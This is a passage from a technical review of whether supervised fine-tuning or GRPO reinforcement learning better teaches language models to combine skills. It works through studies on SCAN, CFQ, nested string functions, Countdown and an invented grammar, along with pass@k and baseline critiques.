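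Ren and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, such as 63.3% to 51.2% on science. They caution that the total computation differed. SFT also had the advantage of learning from a larger model's solutions, whereas GRPO learned from the model's own attempts.

None of this shows that the models learned to handle new combinations of skills in the strict sense. A model that trains on mathematics and improves at programming has transferred some of what it learned, but nobody recorded which skills each programming problem combines or whether the model had already trained on that combination.

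### As many solutions as reinforcement learning

Comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning usually match the number of problems. But reinforcement learning uses several attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses only one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference explains the gap in generalization.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Its average score on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 33.8% to 43.8%. They then fine-tuned the original model on solutions from two sources, the model they had just trained with GRPO and the stronger Qwen3-14B:

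| SFT training set | Solutions from the GRPO-trained model | Solutions from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem (about 15,000) | 38.7 | 34.9 |
| As many solutions as GRPO sampled (138,264) | 43.7 | 36.7 |

SFT performed slightly worse than GRPO when matched only on the number of correct solutions, 39,623. With the full number of solutions, SFT performed as well as GRPO, provided that the solutions came from the GRPO-trained model. Solutions from the stronger model were much less useful in any quantity. Hou and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text close to what it would write itself.

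The best result, 44.4%, came from a mixture with 10% of Qwen3-14B's solutions. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalize better than reinforcement learning, but a tie is the safer reading, because the lead of 0.6 points is only about one standard error and they trained each model once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and GRPO scored 42.5%.

In the largest set, 98,641 of the 138,264 solutions ended in a wrong answer, and SFT trained the model to imitate those too. The wrong solutions seem to have done no harm, since replacing about 10,000 of them with new correct ones left the average at 43.4%. In the sample it graded, Qwen3-32B judged the intermediate steps wholly or mostly right in 91% of the wrong solutions.

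More computation doesn't explain the improvement, because scores outside mathematics fell when Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of solutions while using about the same amount of computation. Ren and colleagues found repetition helpful, but their solutions were long and came from a larger model, so one pass may not have been enough to learn from them.

Hou and colleagues think that larger sets help because they include rarer solution methods. They had a language model label the methods used, such as proof by contradiction or the pigeonhole principle. A set with one solution per problem covered 101 methods, and a set with eight per problem covered 132. When they removed solutions that used the rarest methods, the fine-tuned model used those methods less often on other benchmarks.

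Ordinary SFT reproduced the average gain from reinforcement learning, which is good evidence against the loss as the cause of poor generalization. This doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because the useful solutions came from a model already trained with it.

Two versions of MMLU-Pro account for 3.7 points of the 5.1-point gap in average score between GRPO and SFT on one solution per problem. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, although guessing among ten options would give about 10%. It probably failed to give its answers in the expected form, so some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning.

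Of the 12 benchmarks, GroundCocoa tests compositional reasoning most directly, using flight bookings that must satisfy several conditions. The model scored 34.7% before training, 34.8% after GRPO, and between 33.2% and 37.0% after SFT on one solution per problem, so neither method made much difference.

### Facts that stay separate

Training on examples that combine facts doesn't always help. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests GPT-2 models on questions that chain two facts, such as "In which country is the city where this person was born?" After fine-tuning on single facts, the models recalled them almost perfectly but answered two-fact questions no better than chance. Adding two-fact questions to the fine-tuning data raised accuracy to only 8% on one group of subjects and didn't improve it on a second group, whose facts the training had never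 combined. A version with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned only on single facts, did no better on two-fact questions.

The paper attributes the failure to pretraining. In the card game, the prompt states the value of each card, and the model only has to use it. Here the model has to retrieve both facts from its own weights, and a few more fine-tuning examples may come too late to change how it stored them.

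## Rewarding the whole output instead of each token

If the SFT loss is at fault, training that scores complete outputs should make a model better at combining familiar parts in new ways. Fu and Liu tested this on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems.

### How GRPO works

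For each input, the model samples a group of outputs, and a program gives each output a reward R. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

Suppose a model tries "jump twice and turn left" eight times and gets it right twice. With a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct output has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct outputs and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

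GRPO therefore still adjusts the model token by token, but all the tokens in an output share one advantage. If a wrong output is JUMP LTURN JUMP, training lowers the probability of its first JUMP too, although that token is correct. But the correct outputs also begin with JUMP, and training on them raises that probability. Advantages in a group always sum to zero, so if all eight outputs have the same length and begin with JUMP, the updates from that token cancel out. The remaining updates come from the tokens where correct and wrong outputs differ.

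Two restraints keep the model from changing too fast. One is clipping, which limits how far a single group can move a token. If r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the output, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, the group's rewards stop raising the probability of a token in a correct output once it has risen by 20%. The other restraint is a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually the SFT model that training started from. If q is the reference model's probability for a token and p is the current model's, the penalty is proportional to q/p − log(q/p) − 1. This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.19 when training has raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

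The original GRPO also divides each output's contribution by its length, so each token in a long wrong output is penalized less than each token in a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this biases the model towards longer responses, and that dividing by the standard deviation biases training by weighting questions differently depending on their difficulty.

### Groups that give no signal

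If all eight outputs are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all eight are right. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that with rewards of 0 and 1, the size of an update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

| Correct outputs out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Standard deviation |
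|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the model solves an input with probability p, the outputs in a group of eight all succeed or all fail, and so give no signal, with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries, that is 99.2% of groups. If a round of SFT first raises its success rate to 25%, that share falls to 10%. A model that has never seen COGS's logical forms will almost never produce an exact match, so it needs SFT first.

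*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested several reinforcement learning methods on a simple graph search task where the model never earned a reward. All of them failed, including some designed for this situation. Partial credit can replace the warm-up on some tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), GRPO made no progress on a programming task when Qwen3-4B had to pass every test to earn a reward. The model began to learn when the researchers rewarded it for the share of tests it passed, and they could then switch to the all-or-nothing reward.

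Too much SFT causes the opposite problem. At a success rate of 99%, all eight outputs are right in 92% of groups. A fine-tuned model presumably gets nearly all of SCAN's training commands right, so most groups sampled for those commands would give it no training signal. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that models gained less from reinforcement learning after excessive SFT. Jin and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning helped only when it started from a middle stretch of SFT.

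### Fu and Liu's two rewards

After a round of SFT, Fu and Liu trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using eight outputs per input. They compared two rewards. The binary reward is 1 if the output matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise. The composite reward adds partial credit for primitives (weight 0.1) and structure (weight 0.2).

For "jump twice and turn left", the reference answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN. Its primitives are JUMP and LTURN, and its structure is x₁ x₁ x₂, meaning one action done twice and then a different one. If the model writes JUMP LTURN JUMP, the parts are:

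- Exact match: 0
- Primitives: the output contains both required actions, so 2/2 = 1
- Structure: x₁ x₂ x₁ agrees with x₁ x₁ x₂ only in the first position, so 1/3

The composite reward is 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.17, while the binary reward is 0.

Partial credit gives a signal even when every output in the group is wrong, but that signal can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose seven outputs are JUMP LTURN JUMP and the eighth is JUMP LTURN LTURN, which agrees with the correct structure in two positions and earns 0.23. The other seven earn only 0.07 less, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of that difference. The eighth output gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct output in the group would get under the binary reward.

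### Gains on four benchmarks

Training with either reward outperformed SFT for both models on every benchmark. The gains ranged from 0.31 percentage points on one CFQ split to 11.56 on SCAN's length split, where the composite reward raised Llama's score from 11.88% to 23.44%. On that same split, the binary reward improved one model by 6.61 points and the other by 4.27. On CFQ's MCD3 split, it improved the two models by 4.04 and 2.87 points.

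In Fu and Liu's results on SCAN's length split, the composite reward raised Llama's score by at least 4.95 points more than the binary reward did. This suggests that the choice of reward matters on this split, although Fu and Liu conclude that it makes little difference and that a binary reward is enough. The split has 3,920 test commands, so a gap this large is unlikely to come from the choice of test items, but it could vary between training runs.

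Even the best SCAN result is only slightly better than the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's small network reached in 2018. On CFQ, by contrast, the fine-tuned baseline already scored about 78% on MCD3. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned in 2022 averaged 53.4% over the three MCD splits, so the newer model and its SFT may explain much more of the progress on CFQ than the rewards do.

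Fu and Liu list 3,000 test examples for COGS. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* gives that as the size of the ordinary test set, while the set with new combinations has 21,000. But Fu and Liu's scores in the low eighties suggest that they did test new combinations, perhaps on a sample, because even the 2020 networks got 99% of ordinary test sentences right.

To see which part of the composite reward mattered, Fu and Liu also trained Llama with each form of partial credit separately. These are the scores in percent:

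| Partial credit | CFQ MCD3: primitives | Structure | Exact match | SCAN length: primitives | Structure | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.66 | 90.46 | 83.44 | 97.96 | 92.41 | 23.44 |
| Primitives only | 98.58 | 88.43 | 81.60 | 97.81 | 89.72 | 20.97 |
| Structure only | 98.32 | 90.19 | 82.73 | 97.19 | 92.15 | 22.13 |

The combination did best, but the "primitives only" result is surprising. With that reward, Llama scored 20.97% on SCAN length, nine points more than after SFT. JUMP LTURN JUMP and JUMP JUMP LTURN earn the same credit for primitives, so this reward shouldn't teach a model about order or repetition. Fu and Liu say they used one reward at a time in these runs. If the exact-match reward was indeed switched off, much of the gain must come from something other than rewarding correct outputs, possibly just the additional training.

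A high structure score can also be misleading. If the correct answer has 24 actions and a model gets the first 22 right and then stops, its output matches 92% of the structure. A model that usually stops too soon could therefore still score 92.41% on SCAN length.

### A test of copying

Fu and Liu also tested whether rewards make a model less likely to copy. They split each wrong output into trigrams (runs of three tokens) and looked up how common each trigram was in the training outputs. They left out any trigram that also occurs in the correct answer.

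Suppose the correct answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN LTURN and the model writes RUN JUMP JUMP LTURN. The wrong output has two trigrams, RUN JUMP JUMP and JUMP JUMP LTURN. The second also appears in the correct answer, so only RUN JUMP JUMP counts. If it makes up 2% of all trigrams in the training outputs, the score for this output is 2%. A high average score means the model's mistakes consist of common training fragments.

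On CFQ and GeoQuery, the average was lower after GRPO than after SFT, and the composite reward lowered it more than the binary reward did, especially on CFQ. Fu and Liu take this as evidence that SFT encourages models to rely on frequent patterns and that rewards reduce this tendency.

However, the two models made mistakes on different inputs. If GRPO mainly corrected outputs that contained common fragments, the average over the remaining mistakes would fall even if the model's outputs for the remaining inputs had not changed. Comparing only the inputs that both models got wrong would avoid this problem. The test is also less direct than the one Qiu and colleagues used, which counted whole training outputs that a model repeated.

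### Longer outputs and a missing phrase

On SCAN's length split, Fu and Liu grouped the test commands by the length of the correct output. Accuracy generally declined beyond 26 actions under every training method. GRPO's lead over SFT was largest on the shortest outputs, those with 24 to 26 actions. Fu and Liu conclude that longer compositions remain difficult even with rewards for whole outputs.

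Length may not be the main reason. "Walk around left thrice" needs 24 actions by itself, and training stops at 22, so no training command can contain it. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, point out that about 80% of the test commands contain a phrase of this form, with "walk", "look", "run" or "jump". SCAN's grammar is small enough to count the others exactly:

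| Actions in correct output | Test commands | Commands without such a phrase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–26 | 1,296 | 584 | 45% |
| 27–30 | 1,472 | 64 | 4% |
| 31–35 | 704 | 128 | 18% |
| 36–48 | 448 | 0 | 0% |

A model that solved every command without the missing phrase and failed every command with it would score 45% on the shortest outputs and 0% on the longest. Its accuracy would fall sharply beyond 26 actions even if length made no difference. Researchers would have to report accuracy with and without the phrase at each length to separate the effect of length from the effect of the phrase.

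Such a model would score 19.8% overall, since 776 of the 3,920 commands lack the phrase. Llama with the composite reward solved about 919, so it must have solved at least 143 commands that contain "around left thrice" or a similar phrase. It therefore generalized to some of those commands, but possibly to as few as 5% of them.

Models tend to stop too early on this split. GRPO's division by length, where a training program uses it, penalizes long wrong outputs less, so it might also raise scores without teaching a model anything about "around" or "thrice".

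### One try and ten tries

Fu and Liu next sampled up to ten outputs per input and measured pass@k:

| Training | SCAN length, pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | CFQ MCD3, pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11.02 | 20.69 | 23.77 | 77.90 | 82.21 | 83.28 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 18.57 | 21.10 | 23.81 | 81.57 | 82.66 | 83.42 |
| GRPO, composite reward | 23.85 | 24.21 | 24.39 | 83.42 | 83.53 | 83.61 |

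With one try per command on SCAN's length split, GRPO with the composite reward scores almost 13 points higher than SFT. With ten tries, the lead is 0.62 points, or about 24 commands. The fine-tuned model could already solve nearly as many commands, but not reliably. On the commands it solved at least once in ten tries, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 98% after GRPO.

To succeed as it did, the SFT model must have learned enough about the rules to give the correct output a substantial probability. There are about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of 24 actions, so ten random guesses would almost never include the right one. This counts against the view that token-level training can't capture the structure of a whole output.

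Fu and Liu accept that GRPO mainly improves the ranking of outputs. *DeepSeekMath* had reported the same pattern in mathematics, where reinforcement learning left pass@k unchanged but raised the accuracy of a majority vote among k outputs. For the vote to become more accurate, the model's most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on some problems, so GRPO did more than make the model repeat the same answers more consistently.

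Better ranking helps anyone who wants a single answer. But it means that for most of the newly solved commands, the model already had the ability to combine before GRPO. Ten samples are too few to settle whether rewards can ever create this ability, although *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) also found that GRPO's advantage over its SFT starting point had disappeared by 512 samples.

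### The target output is still there

Fu and Liu's binary reward is 1 only if the model's output is identical to the reference answer. If p is the probability that the model produces that answer, the average reward is also p, and the SFT loss for the same example is −log p. So although Fu and Liu present rewards as an alternative to imitating target outputs, both methods train the model to increase p. The methods differ in how much weight they give to each input.

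The difference is the extra weight of 1/p that Wu and colleagues identified in SFT. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what this weight does by expanding the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k for that input. Maximizing the average reward uses only the first term, pass@1. Maximizing log p, as SFT does when there is one correct output, also raises pass@2, pass@3 and so on. This fits the result that rewards improved pass@1 far more than pass@10.

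GRPO lies between SFT and plain reward maximization because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For an input that the model solves 1% of the time, a given rise in p counts 100 times as much in SFT as in plain reward maximization, and about 10 times as much in GRPO with large groups. For an input it solves half the time, the rise counts twice as much in both SFT and GRPO as in plain reward maximization.

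The composite reward depends on the reference answer even more, because it also needs the answer's primitives and structure. A reward depends less on a particular target when a task has many correct outputs. Jin and colleagues point out that a hand in the card game often has several valid equations. SFT raises the probability of the one in the training data at the expense of the others, whereas a reward can accept any of them. A reward for GeoQuery could similarly accept every query that returns the right answer, which is how Herzig and Berant scored their models.

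GRPO also differs from SFT in that it learns from the model's own attempts and makes the mistakes in them less likely. *DeepSeekMath* compared related methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two sets of mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on correct outputs worked better when the current model generated them than when the original SFT model did, and GRPO worked better still. These differences might help on SCAN too, but they concern where the training text comes from and how training weights it, not whether the method uses target outputs.

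### An unequal baseline

Fu and Liu compare a model trained with SFT alone to one trained with SFT and then GRPO. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning requires more computation but don't report an SFT baseline with the same amount of extra training. The gains could therefore come partly from longer training.

The natural control is to continue SFT from the same starting point for as long as GRPO ran, and to test the model at several stages. Rejection fine-tuning is not a useful control here, because a correct output on these benchmarks is identical to the target, so it would just be more SFT on inputs the model can already solve. The result of continuing SFT is hard to predict, since more SFT made Chu and colleagues' model worse under a changed rule, while Ren and colleagues' model improved over eight passes through its data.

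Errors in a baseline can be as large as most of the gains Fu and Liu report. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the SFT baselines in several papers on mathematics. Fixing both raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. In another paper's setup, better settings such as a higher learning rate raised the average by 5.5 points. There is no evidence that either problem affected Fu and Liu's baseline, but their gain of three or four points on CFQ is smaller than either correction. Their 11.56-point gain on SCAN length is about twice as large as either correction, so a poorly tuned baseline is less likely to explain all of it.

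## Whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills

On SCAN's length split, training with Fu and Liu's rewards raised accuracy by almost 13 points when the model had one try per command, but the gain nearly disappeared with ten tries. This fits the sharpening view, which holds that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give correct solutions it could already produce. The opposing view, as Setlur and Kumar describe it, is that reinforcement learning produces strategies that the original model never samples. For compositional generalization, the dispute is about whether a model that has learned two skills separately can learn from rewards to apply one to the result of the other.

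### Hundreds of tries

Researchers use pass@k with k in the hundreds to try to determine whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. If the original model solves a problem at least once in 256 tries, training can't have created the ability to solve it. If the original model fails every time and the trained model succeeds easily, training may have added that ability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models did better with few tries per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, the share of problems solved within 128 tries was about nine percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

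Training can lower pass@k when it concentrates on problems that the model already solves fairly often. Suppose a base model solves problem A half the time and problem B once in a hundred tries. Its average pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is 96%. If training makes A certain and B impossible, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@256 falls to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that such losses fall mainly on problems like B, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but would probably solve within a few hundred tries. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

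*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, which compares nine base models with versions trained to reason, also favours sharpening. The researchers kept each base model's own reasoning mechanisms and added a classifier to decide when to use each one. This closed about 76% of the gap to models trained with reinforcement learning, but only 11% of the gap to models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions can extend the range of problems a model can solve. This evidence suggests that SFT, rather than reinforcement learning, adds abilities, contrary to the slogan that SFT memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes.

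### Lucky guesses and hidden steps

Pass@k can make a base model seem to have abilities it lacks, because a model given enough tries can guess the right answer. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers. The model solved every problem within 8,192 tries, but a program that picked among the 30 answers at random would solve about 99% of the problems within 128 tries. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, so guessing doesn't explain those successes.

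Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of a model's outputs are correct. On five mathematics tasks outside the training range, the base model answered correctly at least 80% of the time on 1.1% of problems, compared with 12.0% for a version trained with GRPO. The 80% threshold excludes problems solved only by lucky guesses, but the result doesn't settle the dispute because sharpening would also raise reliability.

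Pass@k can also make a model seem to have gained a new ability when it has only become more accurate at each step. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a five-step problem in which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If errors are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and will probably fail all 128 tries. Increasing the accuracy of each step to 70% raises the success rate to 16.8%, so a problem that seemed impossible becomes solvable even though the model has learned nothing about combining steps.

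Wang and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills, using invented algebras and Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. In one algebra, letters stand for the numbers 0 to 25 and add position by position, so (A, C, Z) plus (B, B, C) gives (B, D, B). The researchers trained the models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on problems that needed two to five. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 tries before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight afterward. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but it could equally mean that the models already knew how to chain operations and only became more accurate at each one.

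The test's result also depends on the model's size and the task. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version on competition mathematics, but a 32-billion-parameter base model did not. On logic puzzles that pretraining data probably covers less well, training extended what both sizes could solve.

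### Functions without definitions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a task that is hard to guess and that pretraining can't have covered. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, `func_16` removes adjacent repeated characters and `func_15` puts brackets around each character. The order of nested functions matters:

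- `func_15(func_16("aab"))` → «a»«b»
- `func_16(func_15("aab"))` → «a»«a»«b»

Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked out the results of single functions with their definitions in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorize what each function did. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and had to predict the result of either a single function or two nested ones. The researchers used some of the functions for this stage and kept the others for the test, so the test combined functions that the model knew but had never practised combining.

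| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, two functions | 64% | about 30% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% or less to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. Rejection fine-tuning on the same two-function problems raised three-function accuracy by less than one percentage point. Both methods learned from the model's own outputs, so the source of the text can't explain the difference. The amount of text probably can't explain it either, because reinforcement learning used about 154,000 outputs over 600 steps, and six rounds of rejection fine-tuning on 50,000 problems probably sampled more.

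The single-function run rules out the explanation that Wang and colleagues suggest. After that training, the model got about 90% of single functions right. If it had been able to combine them, and errors were independent, it would have solved about 73% of three-function problems. It solved almost none because it couldn't chain the functions, so improving the individual steps wasn't enough here.

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the responses to three-function problems. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for example by working out only one function, and over 35% misread its structure. Rejection fine-tuning barely changed this. After reinforcement learning on two functions, no response ignored the nesting, 28.1% were correct, and 55% followed the right plan but got a function wrong. Some functions lengthen the string, which may make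 later steps harder and partly explain why accuracy still falls quickly as nesting gets deeper.

As the number of tries increased to 1,024, the gap between the starting model and the trained one narrowed on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but widened on harder problems. At five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one try to about 25 points with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning looks like mere reranking only where a model already has the skill.

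However, their data also show that the starting model could solve many two-function problems given enough tries. Reinforcement learning apparently taught the model to combine two functions reliably rather than occasionally, and this ability then extended to deeper nesting. The first stage may also have weakened the ability, because its 116,000 training examples never nested one function inside another. An instruction-tuned Llama can presumably follow nested functions when it sees their definitions, so the second stage may have partly restored an ability that the first had suppressed. Testing Llama on nested functions before and after the first stage, with the definitions visible, would help show whether this happened.

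Other studies also found that practice on single skills transfers poorly to tasks that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on isolated mathematics skills after reinforcement learning but still struggled to combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on single insertions or deletions in data structures such as search trees. The model improved little or not at all on sequences that mix the two. They also used SFT to train the model on correct step-by-step solutions to mixed sequences. The SFT model did well on problems of the lengths used in training, but its performance fell sharply on longer ones, where GRPO did better.

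### From strings to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill of combining carries over to another task. In Countdown, a model has to reach a target using given numbers, for example 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). They fine-tuned Llama on basic Countdown problems as well as on the string functions, then applied reinforcement learning to strings only. These are its scores on Countdown with three numbers:

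| Reinforcement learning on strings | Countdown, three numbers |
|---|---|
| None | about 17% |
| Single functions | about 20% |
| One and two functions | 35% |

With four numbers, the last model scored about 6% and the others close to zero. A model with the same string training but no Countdown fine-tuning failed completely, so the general skill helped only when the model also had the component skills for Countdown. The gain is surprising because the tasks have little in common. A model combining string functions follows a given plan, but in Countdown it has to find one. The model may have learned something broader than how to nest functions, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

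More numbers also make a Countdown solution longer, so success on larger problems could reflect length rather than a new structure. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) separate length from structure by drawing each solution as a tree. The tree for (a + b) × (c − d) is balanced, while the tree for a − (b × (c + d)) leans to the right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with tree shapes that had not occurred in training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-leaning trees, even at the same depth, so structure matters separately from length.

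Larger models show a similar gain on ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Adding these pairs to reinforcement learning raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. But these models could already solve many of the chains, so the gains could reflect sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

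### A model with a known past

Nobody can be sure what Llama learned about nesting in pretraining. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) avoids this problem by training a 12-layer Transformer from scratch on an invented grammar. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more strings. For example, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd*, and *s* to *iq*. Each rule also works in reverse, so *nd* contracts to *q*. The pretraining data consisted of random chains of single expansions and contractions.

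After pretraining, the model had to contract a longer string to one letter within 256 tokens. For example, three ordinary steps turn "ndiq" into "qiq", then "qs", then "a". The reward was 1 if the steps had the right format and ended in the correct letter, even if some of the steps were invalid.

Because the rules are known, a program could classify every step:

| Step | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
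| nd → q | primitive | It is a rule of the grammar |
| nds → a | macro | It merges nd → q and qs → a, one after the other |
| ndiq → qs | parallel | It applies nd → q and iq → s at once |
| ndi → a | spurious | No sequence of rules produces it |

Pretraining contained only primitive steps. The hard test problems needed more primitive steps than fit into 256 tokens, so a model had to find shortcuts. There were 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. The pretrained model solved none on the two hardest levels in 1,024 tries. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 tries.

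Early in training, successful solutions used mostly primitive steps. Macro steps became more common from about update 5,000 and had overtaken primitive steps by about update 12,500. Parallel steps spread later. By the end, most macro steps were ones the model had already used at earlier checkpoints, so it was accumulating shortcuts and reusing them.

Rejection fine-tuning used the same problems and the same number of samples per problem. It improved faster at first, then levelled off. It also produced plenty of shortcuts, but many were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by looking at how the two methods treat one group of outputs. Suppose that n of G outputs are correct, and that a certain step occurs in k⁺ of the correct ones and k⁻ of the wrong ones. The direction in which GRPO changes the step's probability depends on

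$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

For example, a model might produce two correct outputs and two wrong ones, with a spurious step in one of the correct outputs and both of the wrong ones. The step's share among correct outputs minus its share among wrong outputs is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong outputs and trains the model to copy the step from the correct one.

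Abdulsalam and colleagues themselves derive a limit to this explanation. With unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning pushes the model in the same direction as a basic policy gradient. Its disadvantage comes from repeatedly copying small batches of accepted outputs. The form of the SFT loss therefore does not fully explain the gap, and larger samples might narrow it.

The experiment is also narrower than the phrase "new reasoning strategies" suggests. The hard problems are hard because of the token limit, and the pretrained model might solve some of them with primitive steps if it had more tokens. The experiment shows only that reinforcement learning added valid ways of doing several known steps at once.

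Pretraining also had to prepare the model for this by giving it practice with chains of contractions. When contractions in the pretraining data seldom followed one another, shortcuts never became established. Abdulsalam and colleagues made a control dataset with about as many contractions as a more successful dataset but fewer in a row, and the model trained on it did much worse.

The researchers repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. SFT taught the model to remove one gate at a time, and it again had to find shortcuts to stay within the token limit. At four increasing levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits each, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 tries after GRPO, whereas the SFT model rarely solved any in 1,024. Every counted solution was valid throughout. GRPO had required two kinds of shortcut, both based on spotting a part of the circuit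 with a constant value. The model correctly used a third shortcut of this type on 7 of 9 circuits. It did not use a structurally different one, simplifying "(X and Y) or X" to X, on any of the 11 circuits where it applied.

### No gain without an example

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came to a more negative conclusion with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their problems use arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap around after 10, and symbols replace the numbers. Some problems join several parts, each of which needs the answer to the one before. Without the symbols, a two-part problem might look like this:

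- Part 1: 5 times x is 5, so x = 1.
- Part 2: y plus the answer to part 1 is 1, so y = 0.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned one model on single problems and two-part problems, and another on single problems only. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. The first model improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, even though it had learned the individual skills. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't create it, and they note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' work.

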